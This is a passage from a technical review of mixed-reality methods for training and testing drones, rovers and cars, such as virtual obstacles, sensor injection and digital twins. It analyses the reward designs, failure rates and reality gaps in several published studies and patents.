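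Nine failures are too few to measure either rate well. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.2% to 2.4% for the virtual window and about 1.8% to 10% for the physical one. If the two windows were equally hard and every attempt were independent, at least six of the nine failures would occur at the physical window only about 1% of the time. There was probably a real difference, but this calculation overstates the evidence for it because attempts in the same flight are not independent. They share a battery, sensor calibration and lighting, and one bad flight can produce several failures.

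The two counts also measure different things, because a person may take over from a drone that would have got through the physical window, while nobody needs to take over from one that is about to hit a virtual window. A physical crash can end a flight, which may be why flights at the physical window included fewer attempts.

The order of the tests is also uncertain. MIT News describes the physical window as the final test of an algorithm that the team had already tuned on the virtual one. In what appears to be a summary of the same experiment, Guerra and colleagues mention the flights with the live camera before those with simulated images, but they may not have been listing them in the order they took place. If the physical flights came first, they could not show that practice on the virtual window carried over to the real one. However, Guerra and colleagues report that the error in the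 drone's estimates of its own motion was comparable with both kinds of image.

Even if MIT News gives the right order, the test lacks a baseline, because nobody reports flying the untuned algorithm through the physical window. The results show that an algorithm tuned on virtual images can work with physical ones, but not how much the virtual practice improved it.

### What virtual crashes save

The benefit of breaking fewer drones is easier to see. Srivastava, Kulkarni and colleagues, who wrote *VizFlyt* (2025), teach drone programming at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. In an earlier version of their course, students flew small commercial drones through physical obstacles. About eight drones and ten batteries broke completely. Students reported more than 20 crashes per project on average and spent about 40% of their time on hardware problems.

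The group then built a newer system similar to FlightGoggles. It creates a virtual scene from about 600 photographs in roughly five minutes and renders more than 100 pictures a second. When the drone hits a virtual object, the physical drone lands. Over eight months of testing, nine lab members broke or burnt out $125 worth of parts. The comparison with the old course somewhat favours the new system, because the lab members flew a different drone and presumably had more practice than the students. Even so, eight months of flying around physical obstacles would very likely have cost them more than $125 in parts.

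In the fastest test, the drone avoided virtual trees at up to 5.3 metres per second in a netted room 11 metres long, which takes about two seconds to cross at that speed. The steering program used a standard method that treats the goal as pulling the drone and obstacles as pushing it away. As at MIT, it did not use reinforcement learning. Srivastava and colleagues report no flights among physical trees.

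### A drone that learned to explore

In *Autonomous Single-Image Drone Exploration With Deep Reinforcement Learning and Mixed Reality*, Devo, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained a drone with reinforcement learning and introduced mixed reality only after training was over. The drone had to explore unfamiliar rooms with a single camera. At each step, its policy received one small colour picture and chose one of 11 moves.

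The policy learned in simulation, where eight copies of it explored rooms and corridors for 1,500 episodes of 1,800 steps, or at least 2.7 million steps. A physical drone taking one step a second would have to fly non-stop for at least a month to match that. After each episode, the simulator randomly changed the walls, lighting and surface patterns.

As in Cambridge, the learning software consisted of an actor and a critic. The critic is needed only during training, so the researchers gave it information a drone would not have in an unknown building, such as a map of the obstacles and the drone's exact position. A version whose critic received only the camera picture explored much less.

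Unlike the Cambridge reward, the reward here had no penalty for collisions. The researchers divided the floor into a grid of 35 by 35 cells. If n is the number of cells the drone has not yet explored, their formula comes down to:

reward per step = 1 / (n × (n + 1))

A step earns about 0.0001 with 100 cells left and about 0.009 with 10 left. The drone reaches a high score soonest by exploring fast, and hitting a wall presumably only slows it down. The critic received a signal when the last move had hit an obstacle, but the collision did not change the score.

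The mixed-reality stage then tested the finished policy on a physical drone. The drone flew in a laboratory space of 10 by 5 by 4 metres, while the policy received pictures of a virtual office full of furniture. The system turned each move the policy chose into a target point, and a conventional controller flew the drone there. Eight tracking cameras measured where the drone ended up, and the simulation moved the virtual drone to match. If the virtual office was larger than the laboratory, the system scaled up the measured movements.

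The researchers measured how much of the floor the drone covered in five runs on each of six office floors. The policy covered more than the methods they compared it with, and its results varied less than in the simulated rooms where it had trained. The researchers thought the results varied less because the offices lacked certain wall and floor patterns that had confused the policy in the training rooms.

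This shows that the policy could handle more realistic pictures and a drone that doesn't end up exactly where it should. The researchers did not report how well the drone avoided collisions, so the test gives little evidence about that. The flying was also undemanding, because the drone moved at 0.15 metres per second, about a fifteenth of the speed at MIT, and drag and motor lag hardly matter at that pace. Devo and colleagues left flights with the drone's own camera to future work, so the policy was never tested against a physical wall.

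Researchers at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid trained a policy specifically to avoid collisions, using a harder opponent than the Cambridge traffic. Its drone had to hold its altitude while avoiding a second drone programmed to hit it. According to IPTC's *Flying Smarter and Safer* (2025), an article from the researchers' own centre, the training took 1.2 million steps in AirSim, a Microsoft simulator. The policy succeeded in 91% of test flights, including some in situations that were not part of its training.

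These flights were apparently simulated as well, since the only hardware that IPTC mentions is a small computer board. The researchers ran the policy on the board and confirmed that it could produce a command every 200 milliseconds. This speed matters because two drones approaching each other at 5 metres per second each get 2 metres closer in that time. But the drone was virtual, so the policy was not exposed to real motors or air.

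### A physical floor and a virtual crash

In *Obstacle avoidance for quadrotors using reinforcement learning and obstacle-airflow interactions*, van Dam and van Kampen (2020) describe a drone at Delft University of Technology that learned in flight above a physical obstacle, a floor of artificial grass. The drone descended towards the floor from 1 metre at 0.3 metres per second, and had to detect it and climb away in time.

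The learning software used neither a camera nor a distance sensor. It detected the floor from the extra lift that rotors produce close to a surface. For a helicopter, a classic formula gives the increase as:

thrust near the surface / thrust in open air = 1 / (1 − (R / 4z)²)

R is the rotor's radius and z is its height above the surface. With the drone's 6.4 cm rotors, the extra thrust is about 0.4% at 25 cm but 11% at 5 cm. Drones with four rotors show a stronger effect than the formula predicts. A virtual floor doesn't affect the air, so this drone could not have learned the task in mixed reality.

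The crashes were virtual. When the drone came within 5 cm of the floor, the software recorded a crash and subtracted 2,000 points, and a safety controller sent the drone back up to 1 metre. The controller got the drone's height from tracking cameras around the room. The learner received the penalty but not the height, so it could not use that measurement to decide when to climb.

It had three options: keep descending, hover for half a second, or climb at full thrust for one second. Climbing away above 25 cm counted as a false alarm and carried a penalty of 500 points. Below 25 cm the penalty was between 0 and 50 points, rising as the drone got lower. Van Dam and van Kampen did not use discounting, because they argued that a later collision is no less bad than an earlier one.

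The researchers first trained 100 learners in simulation. The best policy climbed away correctly in 96.4% of simulated descents. On the physical drone, it did so in 16 of 20 descents, with three crashes and one false alarm. A policy with a true success rate of 96.4% would succeed in 16 or fewer of 20 descents less than 1% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suspect the cause was a filter that smoothed the physical sensor readings but delayed them by about 140 milliseconds. The simulator did not include this delay, during which the drone sinks 4.2 cm, about a fifth of the distance between the false-alarm line and the crash line.

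Next, they trained five learners from scratch on the physical drone, with 50 descents each. One of the five also reached 16 correct climbs out of 20, with two crashes and two false alarms. The others did worse. Training each learner took only about 15 minutes, including battery changes. This is quick compared with the millions of steps in the other experiments, but the problem was tiny. The software considered only the previous action and the measured lift, which it sorted into nine ranges. This gave 27 possible situations with three options in each, so it had 81 numbers to learn, whereas a neural network that works from images has many thousands.

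The researchers then tried the successful learner on a 75 by 53 cm box instead of the floor. It climbed away correctly 15 times out of 20 and crashed five times. The crashes reduced the score by an average of 500 points per descent, before any other deductions. Under the researchers' scoring, the drone would have done at least as well by climbing away at the start of every descent without looking for an obstacle.

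van Dam and van Kampen also made a comparison that was missing in Cambridge. They took the best policy from simulation and trained it further on the physical drone, for 100 descents, and repeated this five times. Four times it ended up with the same policy it had started with. The fifth time it learned to climb later, and crashed in 95% of test descents. Practice on the physical machine therefore brought no improvement, even though the simulator had left out the filter delay. With so few situations to choose between, there may have been no better policy to find. A driving policy has far more room to adjust, so this result doesn't settle whether the Cambridge car gained anything from its time on the track.

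### Making one thing physical at a time

The Delft results suggest one possible reason why the MIT drone failed more often at the physical window: a physical frame, unlike a virtual one, disturbs the air around a drone. But van Dam and van Kampen measured only a small effect from the side in a test with a vertical screen, so the air may not have mattered much. The camera may also have contributed. The MIT team switched from rendered pictures to the drone's own camera when it put up the physical window, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

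A further test could have the drone fly through a physical window while still receiving rendered pictures of a virtual window in exactly the same place. Any extra failures would come from airflow or from small errors in lining up the two windows. Switching on the drone's camera afterwards would show the effect of real images. In his thesis, Guerra proposes an augmented-reality extension of FlightGoggles to help with this step from simulated to real cameras.

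The group in Worcester is well placed to try this because it made some of its virtual scenes by photographing the physical obstacle course from its earlier classes. It could put those obstacles back up and fly the same drone through both versions. To tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 280 attempts at each version. At MIT's numbers of attempts per flight, that would take between 8 and 18 flights per version.

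## Adding virtual people to a real robot's sensors: Google's patent application and the SimPRIVE rover

Sensor injection combines virtual and physical scenes in the same sensor data, whereas the MIT drone received pictures of either a virtual room or a physical one. While a robot drives through a physical room, software adds virtual people to the data from its camera or laser scanner before the robot's control software reads it. The robot then has to find and avoid the virtual people against a physical background.

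The Cambridge car did not need virtual objects added to its sensor data, because motion capture and the simulation gave its policy exact positions. A robot in an airport has to work out from pixels and laser distances that something is a person, how far away the person is and where they are heading. If engineers gave it a list of virtual people's positions, it would get no practice at this. Some robots could not use a list, because a single neural network turns their camera images directly into driving commands. A list would also include people the robot's camera would miss because they were behind a pillar or outside its field of view.

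### Writing people into the data

Google's *Training robot control policies* (2024), US patent application publication 2024/0058954, describes how to train a robot by adding virtual people to its sensor data. In its main example, a robot waiter carries drinks across an empty room while its cameras show four virtual people standing there. Developers can also train robots more safely in airports at quiet hours or offices after work, but the robots meet too few people there to learn how to move through a crowd. Injection supplies a virtual crowd while still exposing the robot to real conditions that are hard to simulate, such as carpet or spilled liquid under the wheels and dust on the lens.

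The system first has to determine each sensor's position and direction. Google proposes calculating both from the commands sent to the robot's joints and from positioning data, such as satellite signals or motion-sensor readings. The direction needs to be accurate because a one-degree error would misplace a virtual person 5 metres away by about 9 cm.

Next, the system places the virtual people. It can choose their positions at random or copy the movements of real people in, say, an airport terminal. The simulation contains only these people and a "floating" virtual sensor, which has the same position and direction as the physical sensor but no robot attached. Leaving out the robot, floor and walls saves computing time and shortens the delay.

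The system then replaces the corresponding pixels in the real camera's picture with the virtual camera's view of the people. For a stereo camera, which estimates depth by comparing the pictures from two lenses, the system must draw each person twice, from slightly different angles. For a laser scanner, the system replaces measured distances instead of pixels.

When one virtual person walks behind another, the system compares their distances from the virtual sensor and keeps the closer person's pixels where the two overlap. It can also measure the light in the room and give the virtual people matching shine and shadows.

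All this has to happen before the robot's driving software reads the data. On many robots, each sensor publishes its data as messages, and other programs subscribe to them. Google's injection program intercepts these messages, adds the virtual people and publishes the altered version. The driving software receives data in its usual format, so the same policy can later run on unaltered data.

### One laser scan

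A laser scanner measures how far each beam travels before it hits something. Suppose it sends out one beam per degree and faces a wall 6 metres away. A virtual person, in the shape of an upright cylinder 50 cm across, stands with their centre 3 metres straight ahead. For a beam at angle θ from straight ahead, the distance to the person in metres is:

distance = 3 cos θ − √(0.25² − (3 sin θ)²)

If 3 sin θ is more than 0.25, the beam passes beside the person and the physical measurement stays as it is.

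| Beam | Physical distance | Distance to virtual person | Distance passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 6.00 m | 2.75 m | 2.75 m |
| 4 degrees to the side | 6.01 m | 2.86 m | 2.86 m |
| 5 degrees to the side | 6.02 m | beam misses | 6.02 m |
| Straight ahead, with a physical pillar at 2 m | 2.00 m | 2.75 m | 2.00 m |

Without a pillar, the person changes nine beams, from 4 degrees on one side to 4 degrees on the other. At 1 metre, the person would change 29.

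The row with the pillar uses the shorter of the physical and virtual distances, as Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did on a small car in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. Google describes masking only between virtual objects, and its replacement of laser distances, taken literally, would put the virtual person in front of the pillar. For camera images, Lambertenghi and colleagues drew the virtual objects on top of the physical picture. With a pillar in the way, their scanner would have detected the pillar while their camera image showed the person. This hardly matters on an open indoor track, but in a cluttered room the two sensors could often give conflicting readings.

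### A cylinder around each person

The software puts an invisible cylinder around each virtual person. When the robot enters one, the learning software subtracts a penalty. Each cylinder is wide enough to hold the body plus a buffer, for which Google suggests half a metre or six inches. With a half-metre buffer, a person 50 cm across gets a cylinder 1.5 metres across. The robot can also earn a reward for getting through a crowd without entering any of the cylinders.

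The cylinder does not appear in the sensor data. The simulation detects the crossing from the positions of the robot and the virtual person, and the policy has to learn from images and laser distances how close is too close. As in Cambridge, it can learn from near-collisions before it hits anybody. But the Cambridge penalty rose with every centimetre the robot moved closer, whereas this one applies only once the robot crosses the barrier. With a half-metre buffer, the robot incurs no penalty at 51 cm from a person but does at 49 cm. Google does not say how large the penalty should be or whether it repeats while the robot stays inside the cylinder.

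A barrier of fixed width also does not account for speed. A robot approaching a person head-on at 1 metre per second crosses a half-metre buffer in half a second, while one moving at 0.2 metres per second takes two and a half seconds. A penalty based on time to collision would treat these approaches differently. The virtual people Google describes move at random or along recorded paths and do not react to the robot. If one of them walks into a stationary robot and the software counts this as a crossing, the robot is penalised for something it may not have been able to prevent.

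The application reports no experiments. An inventor can apply for a patent without building the invention, so the document explains how such training could work but is not evidence that it has worked.

The idea is also older than Google's application. Kindred Systems, a robotics company, holds US patent 10,817,134, *Systems and Methods for Training Robots Using Augmented Reality and Machine Learning* (Gildert, Rose and colleagues, 2020). It continues an earlier Kindred patent, US 10,671,240, and traces back to a provisional application from June 2017. In one example, a physical car drives on a closed course while its software receives an image of a toddler on a tricycle near the road. The composite data reaches the software through a "sensor façade", which can have the same interface as the physical sensors.

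Gildert and colleagues apply the method to more than collisions. Their system could add a human arm reaching into the bin a robot arm picks from, to check that the robot can cope with surprises. It could also add grinding noises to a recording of a robot that is working properly, to test whether the fault detector picks them up. They describe training mainly as fitting a model to examples, while Google's application specifies rewards and penalties for virtual encounters. A granted patent is no better evidence of performance than an application, because patent examiners do not measure how well an invention works.

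### A long corridor in a small room

In *SimPRIVE*, Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2025) built a system and ran it on a physical robot. Unlike Google's proposal, it replaces the whole scene with a virtual one. At the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, a small wheeled rover drove around an empty room of 5 by 3 metres while its digital twin drove down a virtual corridor. The corridor contained everyday objects and people standing still, and a QR code marked the end. The navigation software received only computer-generated laser distances and camera images. The rover's physical laser scanner was used separately to keep it from hitting the walls of the room.

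The rover and its twin start in different places and may face different ways, so the system has to convert one position into the other:

twin's position = R × (rover's position − rover's start) + twin's start

R is a rotation by the angle between the starting headings of the rover and its twin. Suppose the rover starts at (1, 1.5), in metres from a corner of the room, and faces east along the room's length. Its twin starts at (20, 5) and faces north along a corridor, so R is a quarter turn to the left. When the rover has driven 2.5 metres east, to (3.5, 1.5), the twin has moved 2.5 metres north, to (20, 7.5).

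At that point the rover is 1.5 metres from the end wall and has to stop. Nesti and colleagues set this threshold by testing how much room the rover needed to stop reliably from its top speed of 1 metre per second. The rule presumably applies only to the space ahead, because in a room 3 metres wide the rover is never more than 1.5 metres from the nearest side wall.

The rover then sends a pause message, which freezes the simulation, and turns on the spot until it has more than 2.5 metres of free space. If only the distance straight ahead counts, the rover has to turn about 143 degrees, which takes 5 seconds. The system then recalculates the offset so that the rover's new heading corresponds to the twin's old one, and the twin continues north from (20, 7.5). The rover can drive only about 1 metre before it has to stop again.

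Pausing the simulation solves the problem of space, but each pause leaves out some of the physical motion the rover is meant to provide. While the rover brakes for a wall, its virtual twin stands still. Before the simulation resumes, the rover's controller repeats the last speed command from before the stop, but the rover needs a moment to reach that speed. If a pause fell in the middle of a swerve around a virtual person, the rover would start the second half of the swerve in a different physical state from the one in which it ended the first.

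The rover also loses some realism because it estimates its position from the rotation of its wheels. It steers by driving the wheels on its two sides at different speeds, which makes them skid. When a wheel slips, the system can count movement that did not happen, putting the virtual twin in the wrong place. A physical robot should add effects like slipping to a test, but here the simulation can miss it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge the position errors and suggest adding motion sensors.

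### A policy trained somewhere else

Nesti and colleagues trained the rover's policy beforehand in a much simpler simulator, with randomly generated corridors and square obstacles. The policy's only input is three laser distances: one straight ahead (f), one 30 degrees to the left (l) and one 30 degrees to the right (r). It outputs a speed and a turning rate. In training, its reward was:

reward per step = −1 + 0.1 × f − 0.1 × |r − l|

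The policy also got 10 points for every 5 metres of progress and 100 for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for each collision. With 3 metres free ahead, 2 to the right and 1 to the left, it loses 0.8 points per step, so it loses as many points in one collision as in 125 such steps. The formula rewards the policy for keeping to the middle of the free space.

It does not distinguish between a person and a box. In the test, the rover's caution around people came from a fixed rule rather than from penalties. A separate program looked for people in the virtual camera picture, and the rover slowed to 0.5 metres per second when the program found one.

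In the published plot, the twin follows a smooth path through the corridor, while the rover's path breaks off and restarts many times within the room. The rover hit none of the physical walls. This shows that the pausing and the coordinate transform work, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the policy avoids obstacles, because Nesti and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or the success rate. Other groups could run repeated trials with the software and instructions from Retis Lab's project page, *SimPRIVE*.

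The researchers also measured delays over 10,000 cycles. Moving the twin and producing the sensor data took 47 milliseconds on average, and the whole round trip, including communication, took 72 milliseconds. The rover travels about 7 cm in that time at top speed. A typical 3D laser scanner takes about 100 milliseconds per scan, so the average delay does not put the policy at an unfair disadvantage. In 15 cycles, however, the round trip took more than 200 milliseconds. If the cycles ran back to back, that happened about once every 48 seconds.

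Nesti and colleagues do not consider these delays critical, because they affect only the virtual world. The delays are not critical to the rover's safety, since it relies on its physical scanner to avoid walls. But a late virtual scan can cause a virtual collision that the policy would otherwise have avoided, distorting the test result.

Virtual collisions did not change the policy during these runs, so the runs were a test, not training. The researchers suggest, but did not try, fine-tuning in the same set-up, so that the software would learn from virtual scenes while the rover moved with its real dynamics. The pauses would make such training slow, since in the example above the rover turns for 5 seconds to gain about 1 second of driving at top speed.

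### Adding objects or replacing the scene

The closest full-size counterpart to Google's proposal, *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023), is also a test system. It inserted virtual people, cars and obstacles into the camera images of a two-seat electric car on a test track. A computer in the car drew the objects with shadows, using the weather, time of day and location to work out the light. The computer compared the objects' distances with the depth measured by the car's stereo camera, so a physical object could hide a virtual one. A safety driver sat behind the wheel.

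The researchers tested two driving programs. The modular one detected obstacles, estimated their paths and braked if it predicted a collision. Otherwise it aimed for 2 metres per second, a fast walking pace. The other was a neural network trained to copy a human driver's braking. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one virtual collision.

| Situation | Modular program | Network copying a human |
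|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0% | 33% |
| Car running a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Pedestrian appearing from behind an obstruction | 96% | 58% |

A human driver who watched the altered video on a screen in the car collided in 8% of runs in the last situation. That was one collision, so there were probably only about 12 runs, but the gap between 8% and 96% is too large to be due to chance. The modular program drove cautiously but had too little time to brake when someone suddenly appeared.

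Shen and colleagues also tested whether virtual objects had the same effect as physical ones. They let the modular program drive towards a physical obstacle on the track, then repeated the run with a virtual copy in the same place. The car stopped without a collision both times, but its final positions differed by 1.09 metres on average. The researchers call the overall reality gap small, although a metre is a lot for a car that is supposed to stop just short of a pedestrian. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but the researchers do not report how much two runs with the same physical obstacle differ.

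With the modular program running, inserting virtual objects took 98 of the 455 milliseconds between taking a picture and issuing a command. At 2 metres per second, the car travels an extra 20 cm in that time. This delay can make a driving program look worse than it is, especially when a pedestrian appears at the last moment.

Both methods use the vehicle's real motors, brakes and tyres. Replacing the whole scene removes the physical sensor data, so a test can miss failures caused by glare, a dirty lens or laser beams that never return from dark surfaces. It can also produce false failures if the software has trouble with computer-generated pictures. Injection keeps the physical background and its sensor noise, but the virtual person may still reflect every laser beam perfectly, so the test would miss a failure to detect dark clothing.

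If the system replaces the whole scene, an error in the robot's position shifts everything together, so the picture remains consistent. With injection, the same error makes the virtual person slide across the floor while the background stays where it is.

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two methods, using the term "mixed reality" only for injection. They ran hundreds of matched tests with a small car in four setups: pure simulation, a physical car with fully virtual sensor data, a physical car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data, and a physical car with physical obstacles. Differences in what the sensors detected changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Injection came closest to the fully physical tests and was the only substitute that reproduced the physical failures. This is good evidence for adding objects instead of replacing the scene,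 at least for stationary obstacles indoors.

Neither source shows whether injection is good for training. If a robot sees only computer-generated people in training, the policy may learn to recognize them by their unusually clean edges or slight sliding instead of their human shape. It would then collect few penalties in training and still drive into a physical person. More realistic lighting makes this less likely, but checking requires putting physical people or dummies in front of the trained robot. Google reports no such trial, and Shen and colleagues used injection only for testing.

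Injection also needs more space. When the rover in Pisa turned away from a wall, its virtual corridor could stay where it was because none of the physical room appeared in the policy's data. With injection, the physical room is the background, so the robot's view of it changes whenever the robot turns. The robot waiter therefore needs a room as large as the one it is meant to cross, and a car needs a test track.

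## Full-size cars in virtual scenes: Ohio State, and Siemens with TU Delft

At Ohio State University, a full-size car drives around an empty parking lot while its software receives sensor data from a virtual street. The researchers replace the whole scene, as the group in Pisa did for its rover, and call the method Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment. *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a substitute for the last stage of development, testing on public roads, where other road users take part without having agreed to.

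### From the parking lot to the virtual street

A connection box cuts the driving software off from the car's real sensors and feeds it simulated data instead. The data then goes round in a loop:

1. A satellite receiver measures the car's position and heading. It uses real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), which corrects the satellite signals with data from a fixed station and can be accurate to a few centimetres.
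2. The car's control unit sends these measurements to a second computer in the car, which runs a driving simulator called CARLA.
3. The simulator converts the position in the parking lot into a position on the virtual street and moves the car's digital twin there.
4. Virtual sensors on the twin record the street from that position, and the simulator sends their data back to the control unit.
5. The driving software chooses how to steer, accelerate or brake, and the real car moves.

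The conversion in step 3, called a frame transformation, is the same rotation and shift that the rover in Pisa needed. Cao and colleagues start the car and its twin facing the same way, so only the shift is needed. If their starting headings differed, the system would need an accurate value for the angle between them. An error of one degree would put the twin 1.7 metres, or about half a lane, to one side after 100 metres of driving.

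The virtual city is larger than the parking lot the car drives in, so Cao and colleagues add roundabouts to the virtual street where the lot ends. The car can then turn back without stopping and continue into the next part of the city. The rover in Pisa, by contrast, had to stop and turn whenever it came near a wall, while the simulation was paused. Researchers can't use the roundabout method to test a long, fast road.

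A full-size car can do damage even in an empty lot, so a safety operator sits in the driver's seat and can take over at any time. The system also stops the car if it leaves a set area.

### A pedestrian with a phone

A real pedestrian can appear on the virtual street without going near the car. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, the pedestrian walked in a separate place nearby, carrying a phone that broadcast their position and heading over Bluetooth. A phone in the car picked up the signal, and the simulator moved a virtual pedestrian to match.

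The car braked according to fixed rules. If its path crossed the pedestrian's, the software drew a square of 6 by 6 metres around the crossing point and calculated how soon each of them would reach it:

time to zone = distance to the square / speed

The car braked if it and the pedestrian would reach the square less than 1.5 seconds apart. It braked lightly if it was more than 2.3 seconds from the square, moderately if it was between 1.5 and 2.3 seconds away, and as hard as possible if it was closer. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the square, travelling at 10 metres per second, and the pedestrian is 3 metres from it, walking at 1.5 metres per second. Both will arrive in 2 seconds, so the car brakes moderately. If the pedestrian is 6 metres away instead, they will arrive 2 seconds after the car, so the car doesn't brake.

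The car stopped in time in all four published runs with the phone link, including some in which a parked car hid the pedestrian. In a run without the link, it hit the virtual pedestrian. Cao and colleagues call some of these runs simulations, so it is unclear how often the physical car did the braking.

The set-up also can't test a likely cause of failure, which is error in the phone's position. This error can easily be 3 metres, or 2 seconds of walking, which is more than the 1.5-second threshold. On a real road, the car might then fail to brake for someone directly in its way. The error can't cause a collision on the virtual street because the pedestrian is always placed exactly at the phone's reported position.

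### A braking policy trained in simulation

The Ohio State group later trained a policy to brake for pedestrians. *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to move the policy to the car in stages, as the car industry does with new software. Each stage replaces something simulated with something physical. The table follows the definitions in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and adds the proving ground.

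| Stage | Physical | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Controller, car and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Control unit and sometimes other parts | Rest of the car, and surroundings |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Whole car | Surroundings |
| Proving ground | Car, track and any obstacles | Nothing |

Usage varies. Cao and colleagues, for example, use "vehicle-in-the-loop" only for tests inside a laboratory, where the car doesn't drive anywhere.

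The braking policy was a double deep Q-network. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the return for each action the car could take, and the car normally takes the action with the highest estimate. To improve an estimate, the software compares it with a target:

target = reward + γ × highest estimate in the next situation

This makes the network's estimates too high. Suppose three actions would each bring a return of −10, but random errors make the estimates −13, −10 and −7. The target uses the highest estimate, −7, so the situation looks better than it is. For a car approaching a crossing, the network could underestimate the danger of not braking.

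A double deep Q-network reduces this bias by using two copies of the network. The current copy picks the action, and an older copy, which the software updates only occasionally, estimates the action's value. The older copy may rate the same action at −11 because its errors are partly different.

The policy received a grid map of the obstacles around the car, the car's own state, points along its route and the times to zone. It chose from a fixed set of steering, throttle and brake commands. Training ran for 1,500 episodes in simulation. The average reward per step was low at first, while the car acted mostly at random, and levelled off at about 0.3 near episode 800. Further training had stopped helping by then, but the policy wasn't necessarily safe.

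Chen and colleagues tested the policy in a scene with two virtual pedestrians walking back and forth over a crossing. The simulated car approached at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and stopped before the crossing. It slowed smoothly at first but braked abruptly near the end. The researchers attribute the abrupt braking to the car being very close to the pedestrians. They report time margins above 4 seconds throughout, meaning that the car and a pedestrian were never both within 4 seconds of the danger zone.

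That margin could still be a short distance, because time to zone depends on speed. Four seconds is 60 metres at 15 metres per second, but only 4 metres at 1 metre per second. It would have been useful to know how far from the zone the car stopped. One scene with one starting speed also gives little idea of how the policy would handle a child running out between parked cars.

The researchers then repeated the test with hardware in the loop. A physical control unit exchanged messages with a model of the car on another computer, so the policy had to cope with real delays between the two. The car again stopped before the crossing. According to the group's later report, the margin stayed above 4 seconds most of the time.

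The test used no physical brakes, so it couldn't show how quickly the real car would respond. Other groups include more of the car at this stage. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a policy for skidding cars turned a physical steering wheel, and the simulator used the angle the wheel actually reached, so any lag in the steering motor also affected the simulated car.

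Chen and colleagues write that data from the Ohio State car model may be inaccurate when the speed is exactly zero, which matters here because a braking test ends with the car stopped.

### What drove the real car

In the January 2025 paper, a person drove the real car to check that the digital twin followed it. The two paths matched perfectly when plotted, which shows that the frame transformation worked. But the simulator calculates the twin's path from the car's satellite position, so an error in that position would appear in both paths, and they would still match.

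The learned policy had still not driven the car by July 2025, when the group completed its final report on a project funded by the US Department of Transportation. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Developing and Evaluating VRU Safety*, write that the policy was "not yet suitable for deployment on real vehicles" because their test ground was too small and the policy had no fixed safety rules to override a bad decision.

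Both reasons make sense. A car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to reach 15 metres per second, and about another 56 to stop at the same rate. The lot also needs room for mistakes, because even with virtual pedestrians, the safety operator could still be hurt if the policy suddenly steers towards a lamp post.

Instead, the group tested a conventional controller on the real car. A virtual cyclist was in the lane ahead, and a planning program calculated a path that changed lanes to get past. The controller used pure pursuit, a standard method that keeps steering towards a point a little further along the path. The car changed lanes between about 17 and 21 seconds into the run and missed the cyclist. It strayed slightly from the path, probably because the satellite positioning ran without RTK corrections that day.

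In this test, a real car avoided a virtual road user, but none of its driving was learned. The test was also modest, because the car only had to follow a path that another program had already made safe.

The same report describes a possible remedy for the missing safety rules, in which a learned policy makes the larger decisions and a conventional controller carries them out within mathematical safety limits. The researchers tried it on two simulated vehicle models. They plan to use the virtual street to compare learned and conventional collision avoidance in the project's third year.

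### Learning to steer at Siemens and Delft

A learned policy did drive a full-size car in Belgium. At Siemens and Delft University of Technology, Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues trained a policy to steer a small electric car along a given path (*Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, 2023). A conventional controller regulated the speed.

The researchers trained the policy with a detailed simulation of the car. They call the simulation a digital twin, although it has its own physics and drives without the real car.

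The reward at each step was:

reward = (1 − heading error / maximum) × (1 − distance from path / maximum) × (1 − steering rate)

The formula multiplies its parts, so a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. A car that is exactly on the path but pointing in the worst direction scores zero. The last part only mildly discourages jerky steering. The steering rate can't exceed 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees) per second, so this factor never falls below 0.82. The formula has no penalty for collisions because there was nothing to collide with.

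### Training on many slightly different cars

Voogd and colleagues prepared the policy for the real car with domain randomisation, which means training it in many slightly different simulations. The policy learns to maximise its average return over all of them. Varying the stiffness of the simulated tyres, for example, discourages steering that works only at one stiffness, because it fails in some runs and lowers the average. Engineers choose the range of variation hoping that it includes the real car.

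But steering that works for many cars is rarely the best for any one of them. Too much variation can do more harm than good, as it did for the simulated model cars that crossed an intersection together.

Voogd and colleagues varied the car's mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness, which covers changes such as extra passengers. They also varied the paths and started each run at a random distance and angle from the path. The policy first learned on computer-generated paths, and when it stopped improving, the researchers switched to paths recorded with the real car in a company parking lot.

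The reward fell sharply at the switch. This shows that the recorded paths, which had noise and bends that the generated ones lacked, were harder to follow. The researchers see the fall as the reality gap, but the car was still simulated during training, so the fall doesn't measure how the real car differs from the model.

They also used a simple form of domain adaptation, which makes data from two settings look alike to the policy. They gave the policy the car's distance and angle from the path instead of its map coordinates. A car 40 cm to the left of its path then looks the same in the simulator and in Belgium, and the policy cannot memorise a particular place.

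Training for 100,000 steps took nearly 12 hours with the detailed model, compared with about 42 minutes with a simple model that ignores wheel slip. If each step covered a twentieth of a second, as in the recorded data, 100,000 steps are about 83 minutes of driving, so the detailed simulation ran about eight times slower than real time. It lacked one of simulation's usual advantages, speed, but it needed no safety driver and could run all night.

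### How well the steering transferred

The researchers compared three policies in simulation and then on the real car, without further training. The figures are average distances from the path.

| Training | Model-in-the-loop | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, then recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
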